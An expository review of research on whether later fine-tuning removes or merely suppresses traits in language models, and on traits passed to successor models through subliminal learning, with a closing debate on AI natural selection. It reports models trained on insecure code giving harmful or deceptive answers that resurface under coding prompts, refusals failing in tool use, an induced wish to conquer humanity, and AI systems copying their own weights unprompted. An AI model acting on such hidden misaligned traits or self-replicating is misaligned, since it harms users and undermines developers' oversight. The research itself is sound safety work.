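In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the share rose to about 99%.

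Such a quick return suggests that the refusal habit had survived, but ten refusals might also teach a model to refuse from scratch. A second experiment rules out this kind of relearning for factual knowledge. A model learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people and then learned to answer questions about them (task A). It was then trained to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people (task B). Within 150 steps of training on B, its accuracy on A fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

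To test how much the model had retained, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on half of task A's questions and tested them on the other half. This retraining could get the model to answer task A's questions again, but it could not teach the facts needed for the other half. Accuracy on that half was nearly 100% for copies taken during those first 150 steps and 96% for copies taken at the end of task B.

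The two tasks had the same format, but their gradients pointed in opposite directions at the start of task B. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this kind of forgetting is likely when tasks are similar in type or format. They attribute it to the lower layers of the network, which connect stored knowledge to the form of a task. Freezing some of these layers during task B raised final accuracy on task A from 11% to 44%, still far below the 96% that retraining recovered.

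### Facts that move together

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how new facts can hide old ones. The model first learned facts about two groups of invented people. The first group's answers, such as home towns and employers, came from one half of the possible answers, and the second group's came from the other half. The model then learned about new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

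Recall of the first group collapsed early, then partly returned as the model learned the new facts, even though the first group never reappeared in training. After that, it declined slowly. Recall of the second group mostly did not collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily.

The explanation uses an associative memory, like the account of similar place names by Kaplan and colleagues. Questions about a home town all resemble each other, so the internal keys of any two facts overlap by roughly the same amount, α. If δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' errors with respect to their representations, a training step of size η moves every old representation by about

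−η α δ̄

Because this shift is the same for every old fact, it preserves the differences between them. But it pushes all of them towards the half of the answers that the new facts use, so the model stops giving the old facts' answers. Smaller changes specific to each fact also accumulate and cause the slow decline. The network rescales its internal activity to a fixed size, so a large shift leaves less room for the details of each fact. The model needs those details once it has begun to learn the new facts individually, so the shift later shrinks.

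In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, old facts recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. The type of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful for the new task and never reversed. Still, removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Poor performance on old facts, even after long training, therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost them.

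### Fast suppression and slow drift

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured suppression and removal separately. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, and three more rounds of replacement produce 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules. Fine-tuning used sequences that followed only three of the six, so the model had nothing new to learn and no explicit penalty for using the other three.

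The researchers measured behaviour by having the model write sequences and counting how often it used a deleted rule. They measured internal representations by taking a sequence written with the remaining rules, replacing one rule with a deleted equivalent, and comparing the model's activations on the two versions. A similarity near 1 meant the model still represented both versions as having the same meaning. They also trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a symbol from the activations) on only the remaining rules and tested it on the deleted ones.

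The share of deleted rules in the model's writing soon fell from 50% to nearly zero. The time a rule took to disappear was proportional to 3^(ℓ/2), where ℓ is its level in the grammar, so rules at the top took about five times as long as those at the bottom. The internal similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model could still use text containing deleted rules to predict what came next.

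Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to noise. Each training batch is a random sample, so the updates fluctuate even when their average no longer pushes the weights anywhere. Under the Adam optimiser, each update has a size of about η, the learning rate. Over t steps, the distance the weights move is therefore roughly

- η t, if the updates keep pushing in the same direction
- η √t, if their directions are random

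The time needed to move a given distance is proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for representational loss, where η is the learning rate. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times as fast and representational loss nine times as fast. Measurements at three learning rates matched both predictions.

In another test, the researchers changed the loss so that training stopped pushing down answers that were already very unlikely. The model's use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations of those rules decayed just as before, so continued suppression was not causing the decay. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of these representations, and sufficiently strong weight decay made it happen sooner.

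A model with about 34 million weights showed a similar separation in natural language. It trained first on documents that switched randomly between English and French, then only on English. It stopped writing French long before step 100. But its representations of French sentences and of the same sentences with the words shuffled became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing information about French sentence structure.

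When French returned to the training data, a model from step 100 recovered it almost immediately. Models from step 1,000 onwards took nearly as long to relearn it as a model that had never seen French. Those 1,000 steps contained about 33 million tokens, only 1% of the original training, so the slower process was not very slow here. The learning-rate tests used only the artificial grammar, so noise is a less certain explanation for the loss of French. Training particular formatting styles out of two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, produced similar separations only in some cases.

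Given these results, a trait's disappearance from the model's behavior after short later training is weak evidence that the model has lost it. Very long training could remove a trait even if the new task is unrelated to it, because noise can damage features that training doesn't consistently push against. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make this kind of loss take a hundred times as many steps. But the number of steps before the loss depends on the model and its training, and features that the new task still uses may last longer because training maintains them.

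### Traits that remain in some situations

Later training may also suppress a trait only in situations like those it covers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to write insecure code, which can also make a model give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They trained a GPT-4o model of this kind on 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful and harmless answers, then asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

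The misaligned answers almost disappeared. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. This is still only about ten answers in 2,400, so the chat training had evidently improved behaviour on code-like prompts too.

The difference was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on one after the other. With 20% insecure code and 80% conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but 22.3% of questions with the coding instruction. Mixed training can teach a model to distinguish the two situations. In a similar experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" safely every time,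 but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip.

The gradient product for single examples suggests why. If the model has learned separate features for chat and code, safe chat examples can correct its behaviour in chat while barely affecting its behaviour in code.

Refusals also differ between chat and tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in chat, then similar requests with access to tools, such as one for placing financial trades. Among the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. A refusal rate measured in chat can therefore be a poor estimate of how a model will act with tools. The study did not compare the same model before and after training, so it does not show that later training caused the difference.

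### Traits that emerge when training targets a linked behaviour

A model can also have a tendency that it never shows until training encourages something associated with it. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) linked pairs of behaviours in Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. For each of three fictional characters, they trained the models on 1,000 documents describing two of the character's behaviours, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the two behaviours.

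The linked behaviour appeared in 0% of answers after either the document training or the question-and-answer training alone. After both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model, with a range of 49% to 93% for Qwen. The table shows the results for Qwen after training on the same documents and then on a different behaviour in response to the same kinds of questions.

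| Behaviour trained in the main experiment | Linked behaviour | Rate of linked behaviour after different training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | Cats: 0%; eagles: 9% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | Artificial intelligence: 0%; chemistry: 10% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | Schoolteacher: 0%; Mickey Mouse: 4% |

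Training a model to prefer eagles closely resembles training it to prefer owls, but it rarely brought out the linked tree preference. A test after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to what another kind will bring out. This selectivity is less surprising for owls, because the instructions for writing the owl documents specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

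Links could also form a chain. Some documents paired the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and others paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a present for classmates. After training on the rubber-duck style alone, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had paired that style with recommending whisky. In the other two chains, the rates were 71% and 100%.

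The linked behaviours could appear without fine-tuning. System prompts that requested only the first behaviour produced the second in 45% to 56% of answers. Adding the internal direction associated with the first behaviour to the model's activations produced the second in up to 60% to 90% of answers. The second behaviour still appeared after the researchers subtracted the part of that direction that overlapped with it, so a simple measure of representation overlap would not fully predict the link.

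The experiment shows that how a later task relates to a trait can determine whether the trait appears, as well as whether training erases it. It does not show that a suppressed trait returns in the same way, because these models had been given descriptions of the linked behaviours but had never displayed them.

### Telling removal from suppression

Good evidence that a trait has been removed requires behavioural tests in many contexts, internal probes and measurements of relearning speed, since any one of these can be misleading alone. The behavioural tests should cover situations similar to those where the model acquired the trait, as well as any known linked behaviours. Even these tests may miss a surviving trait. When Luo and colleagues gave their model the first half of a sequence written partly with deleted rules, it usually continued with the remaining rules, although it could still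 interpret the deleted ones.

Internal probes can detect information that a model no longer uses in its outputs. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a small network in which a useful signal remained just below the threshold for activating an output. Restoring a single setting partly exposed the signal. But a model may represent a behaviour without any tendency to perform it. Probe results also differ from behaviour in chains of models that pass on a preference for owls. Gupta, Saha and colleagues found that a weaker internal refusal signal predicted unsafe tool calls in all five of their models, but restoring the signal prevented only some of those calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

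Slow relearning does not prove that a trait was removed, although fast relearning suggests that it survived. In the grammar experiment, relearning began to take longer while the representations were still intact, because the model first had to undo stronger suppression. In a more extreme example from *DETER* (2026), pretraining suppressed medical knowledge in a model with about a billion weights. That model needed about 20 times as much medical text to regain the knowledge as a model whose pretraining data had excluded medical material needed to learn it.

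All three kinds of test therefore need a comparison with a model that never had the trait. The bilingual experiment included one and found that, after 100,000 steps of English, a relevant French context helped the model predict English text hardly more than it helped a model never trained on French. For a refusal habit, the untreated models in the experiments by Hsiung and colleagues could serve as the comparison.

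## Traits passed down a chain of successor models

A developer, or an AI agent that trains its own successor, can produce the next model in two ways. One is to continue training the predecessor's weights. The successor then starts with all the predecessor's traits and loses a trait only if the new training damages or suppresses it, so the evidence on forgetting applies directly.

The other way to make a successor is to train a fresh copy of a base model on text that the predecessor wrote. For example, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can fine-tune a pretrained model on data from its instruction-tuned counterpart. The fresh copy never had the predecessor's traits, so it has none to forget, and it acquires a trait only if something in the text carries it.

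### Traits that travel through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a developer cannot always block a trait on the second route by removing every trace of it from the text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which a "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues short sequences of numbers. A "student", which starts from the same base model but gets no such instruction, trains on those sequences. The student then names owls when asked about animals. This effect is known as subliminal learning.

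According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. They also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, though only some of the animals they tried carried over clearly. Code and written reasoning could transmit traits as well as numbers could, but the teacher and student had to share a base model or behave very similarly to begin with. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process images, where it grew stronger with more data from the teacher.

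Subliminal learning is a problem for any measure of similarity based on topic. Number sequences are equally unrelated to owls whether they come from a model with a preference for owls or an ordinary one, so such a measure gives both datasets the same score, even though only the first passes on the preference.

The first-order rule suggests how this can happen. Suppose that installing the trait moved the teacher's weights by δ from the base model. Let f be the model's output on a number prompt and h an output that expresses the trait. The teacher's answer to the number prompt then differs from the base model's by about ∇f · δ. A student that starts at the base model and takes one step towards the teacher's answer moves its weights by η(∇f · δ)∇f, which changes the trait by

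η (∇f · δ)(∇f · ∇h)

If a single gradient step installed the trait in the teacher, δ is a positive multiple c of ∇h, and the change becomes

η c (∇f · ∇h)²

In ordinary training, overlap can strengthen or weaken a trait. When a student imitates a teacher from the same starting point, any overlap strengthens the trait, at least for small steps, because the overlap is squared and so its effect is never negative. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result, that a small enough imitation step on any data cannot move such a student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that trained the teacher.

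For example, suppose the trait depends only on the second of two weights, and that δ = (0, 1). One number prompt has an output gradient of (1, 0.1) and another has (1, −0.1). The teacher's answer is 0.1 higher than the base model's on the first prompt and 0.1 lower on the second. With η = 0.5, copying the first answer moves the student by (0.05, 0.005), and copying the second moves it by (−0.05, 0.005). The changes to the first weight cancel, but those to the second add up. Over thousands of prompts, a tiny overlap can produce a noticeable preference. A student from a different base model has different gradients, so the same answers won't necessarily push it towards the trait.

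Researchers disagree about how traits pass from teacher to student in real language models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes one account in which the signal occurs at the few points in a sequence where teachers with different biases would produce different continuations. In another account, fine-tuning adds a single direction to the student's internal activations that stands in for the teacher's instruction. Evidence also conflicts on whether the effect requires an optimiser such as Adam.

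Skills can be passed on in the same way. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) looked for everyday prompts on which a small Qwen model was almost equally likely to choose either of two words. They then gave the same choices to a version of the model with extra training in coding. On one prompt, the original slightly preferred "tie" to "jacket", and the coding model chose "jacket". They trained a fresh copy of the original on 5,664 of these one-word answers, none of which involved code, and it then solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems. Copies trained on the same words matched to the wrong prompts solved 45.9%. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.2 to 9.6 points, so its size is uncertain.

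### An owl preference over ten generations

These experiments cover a single step from teacher to student. Vo and colleagues repeated the step ten times, as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs in which every answer mentioned owls. This was generation 0.
2. The model continued 30,000 random number sequences, and a filter kept only the answers made up of digits, spaces and basic punctuation.
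3. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on the remaining answers and became generation 1.
4. Generation 1 wrote the numbers for generation 2, and so on up to generation 10.

They ran three such lineages. To measure the preference, they asked each model 20 new questions that called for choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. Generation 0 mentioned owls every time, and the original Qwen never did in 300 answers. Across the three lineages, the rate was 55.6% in generation 1 and 21.1% in generation 10. All three still showed the preference in generation 10, with 11 to 15 owl answers out of 60 each.

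The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activations had moved from the original Qwen's toward those of the owl-trained models. To keep this test independent, they took each lineage's direction from the teachers of the other two lineages. At generation 10, the activations still showed about 57% of the teacher's shift in one of the later layers, and the shift was positive on all 20 questions.

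The trait could also be suppressed in the answers while still present internally. When the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, the generation 10 models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, although the internal shift remained positive on every question. The researchers then added the difference in activations between each of these models and the original Qwen to the original's activations. With this addition, the original mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

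### Why a single rate of loss is misleading

Between generations 1 and 10, the owl rate fell from 0.556 to 0.211, which is 0.38 of its earlier value. This is an average retention of 0.38^(1/9), or about 0.90 per generation. Retention in the first step, to generation 1, was only 0.56. If that had continued at every step, 0.3% of answers would have mentioned owls by generation 10, compared with about 34% if retention had been 0.90 throughout.

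Retention also changed after the first step, averaging 0.86 per generation from generation 1 to 5 and 0.93 from generation 5 to 10. Vo and colleagues point out that the first step differs from the rest because the teacher learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers.

The first-order argument suggests another reason for the slowdown, though this is an inference that Vo and colleagues did not test. Students trained on number prompts may recover some parts of the teacher's weight change better than others. If a student recovers a share λ of one part, the next student recovers λ of what is left, and after k generations λ^k remains. The parts with low λ disappear almost at once, while the others fade slowly. The last column of the table shows what would happen if half of the trait had λ = 0.2 and the other half λ = 0.92, values chosen to fit the observed rates.

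| Generation | Observed owl rate | Constant retention of 0.856 | Two parts with different retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 86% | 56% |
| 5 | about 30% | 46% | 33% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 21% | 22% |

Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would eventually disappear. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the owl rates from generation 1 onwards. One falls towards zero, reaching 3% to 4% by generation 30. The other levels off at 23% and fits slightly better, but the data are too noisy to choose between them. The internal shift declined more smoothly, and if it stayed on the same curve, 45% of the teacher's shift would remain after 100 generations.

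### When the chain breaks

The three lineages are not a random sample. Vo and colleagues fixed one random seed in advance but chose the other two because most of those teachers' number answers passed the filter. They trained eight teachers that differed only in their seeds. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

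The teacher with the lowest share of usable examples wrote mostly words and left only 444, and its successors lost the trait. To test whether the small dataset caused this, the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples. The owl rate in its students fell from 36.7% to 3.9% on an older set of questions, close to the original Qwen's 2.5%. A trait can therefore be lost in one generation because the predecessor produces too little usable data, even if the predecessor shows the trait perfectly.

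Data quantity is not the only factor. A teacher with a larger adapter left 4,467 usable examples, and its student mentioned owls in 1 of 60 answers. A student trained on the same number of examples from the successful teacher mentioned owls in 15% of answers.

Every model in these lineages was trained with a LoRA adapter. Vo and colleagues note that in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. But Zhang and colleagues found that coding skill still passed to the student under full training, where the student scored 4.7 points above the control. Whether the effect requires LoRA may therefore depend on the trait and on how researchers choose the data.

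Every generation also started from the same base model. If a developer switched to a new one, traits might not carry over, since most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models failed. But Vo and colleagues cite later work in which ordinary language, unlike numbers, carried traits between different architectures, so a new base model may not be a reliable barrier.

### Chains in which the trait is visible

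Outside such experiments, a predecessor's text would often show its traits openly. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues studied this case with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". They fine-tuned a model to show a trait, had it answer requests for advice, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. They then repeated the cycle.

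The traits mostly faded or held steady. With enough data, bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing stronger. Small changes could alter the outcome. In one set of runs, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth cycle when it had trained on 26. When models learned from free-form documents instead of answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. In both settings, models whose traits grew generally wrote less coherently, and one model ended up producing almost nothing but emojis.

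Roe and colleagues also tried starting each model from its predecessor's weights, using preference training that treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. Traits now grew reliably over several cycles, while the writing stayed fairly coherent. When each cycle restarted from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

The comparison shows that keeping the weights lets small effects of training accumulate from one generation to the next, whereas a restart loses everything the data do not transmit. It does not show that traits grow by default when training continues from the same weights. The preference data rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from the original, including the trait, so the training was related to it.

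### Family trees of public models

Developers have already produced long lineages of models outside the laboratory. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and often fine-tune one another's. It traced which models descended from which and compared the information their developers had posted about them.

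Most descendants kept the recorded traits of their parents. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 cases of inheritance, and the listed task, such as translating or generating text, changed in 23%. Licences tended to move from restrictive or commercial terms towards more permissive ones, sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's licence. Descendants of models that supported many languages tended to list only a few, usually including English. Documentation shrank to about half its length from parent to child.

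Laufer and colleagues found that models with the same parent were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. If each trait had a 15% chance of changing at random, a child would match its parent on 85% of traits, but two siblings would match on only about 72% (0.85 × 0.85), plus a few traits that happened to change in the same way. They conclude that siblings change in similar ways, and suggest market pressures and developers' habits as causes.

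These records contain labels and documents rather than measurements of behaviour. People change the licences, and a model may still speak French when its page lists only English. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often refusals or preferences survive fine-tuning. It does show that inherited traits in a real population of models can change consistently in one direction, so a trait's average survival rate may obscure a steady drift towards whatever developers want or find convenient.

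### Inheritance and natural selection

Whether traits survive also matters to the debate over whether AI systems will evolve by natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they will, and that competition will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at the expense of others. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He considers the second condition easily met because developers copy, modify and imitate existing models, and even a model trained from scratch may reuse earlier datasets and designs.

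Some resemblance is enough for selection to occur, but its strength depends on how much each generation keeps. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, separates the two effects:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the strength of a trait in a model, w is the number of successors the model has, and Δz is the average difference between those successors and the model. Bars and E denote averages over the population. The covariance is positive if models with more of the trait have more successors. The last term measures how the trait changes in transmission, and wash-out makes it negative.

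A simple case shows how the two terms compete. The calculation is an inference, not a finding of any of these studies. Suppose that models with a rare trait have 1 + s successors for every one that other models have, and that each of their successors inherits the trait with probability r. The trait's share of the population is then multiplied by about r(1 + s) per generation, so it spreads only if

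s > 1/r − 1

If r is 0.99, the trait needs an advantage of just over 1%. If r is 0.90, it needs 11%, and if r is 0.56, about 80%. The r values of 0.90 and 0.56 are illustrative and come from the owl experiment, which measured how often a model showed a trait, not how many models inherited it. Wash-out therefore weakens selection for harmful and good traits equally.

High retention has a different risk, which is that a trait nobody selected for can spread and persist. Suppose a developer builds every successor from the best coder out of 100 models, and that model is the only one with some odd preference. The preference goes from 1% of the models to a share r of the next generation, and the share is multiplied by r again in each later generation. With r = 0.90, 90% of models have the preference after one generation and 35% still have it after ten. With r = 0.20, 20% have it after one generation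 and less than 1% after three.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending on factors such as how accurately traits are copied and whether they pass only from parent to offspring. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and redesign systems in large leaps, and both practices weaken the link between ancestor and descendant. Above all, people choose which systems to develop further, much as breeders choose dogs, and can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human control.

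In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They find the comparison with breeding less reassuring because animal breeders chose traits that did not affect human control, whereas developers select for intelligence, which might. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger without becoming harder to control. For deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to pass the trait on and outcompete honest ones over many generations, but developers retrain models that deceive.

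However, retraining may only suppress a trait, and a breeder who looks only at behaviour would not notice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly argue in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model could pass on a trait that it no longer showed, selection against the behaviour would not eliminate the trait. Vo and colleagues list whether this can happen as an open question, since they did not continue a lineage after owls stopped appearing in its answers.

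Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. An agent that copies its weights exactly passes on every trait (r = 1), but the copies do not vary, so selection has no differences to act on. Training a descendant introduces variation, but also the chance that traits wash out. If an agent does both, how fast traits disappear would depend mainly on how often it trains a new model instead of copying an old one, whether the new model starts from the agent's weights, and who writes the training data.
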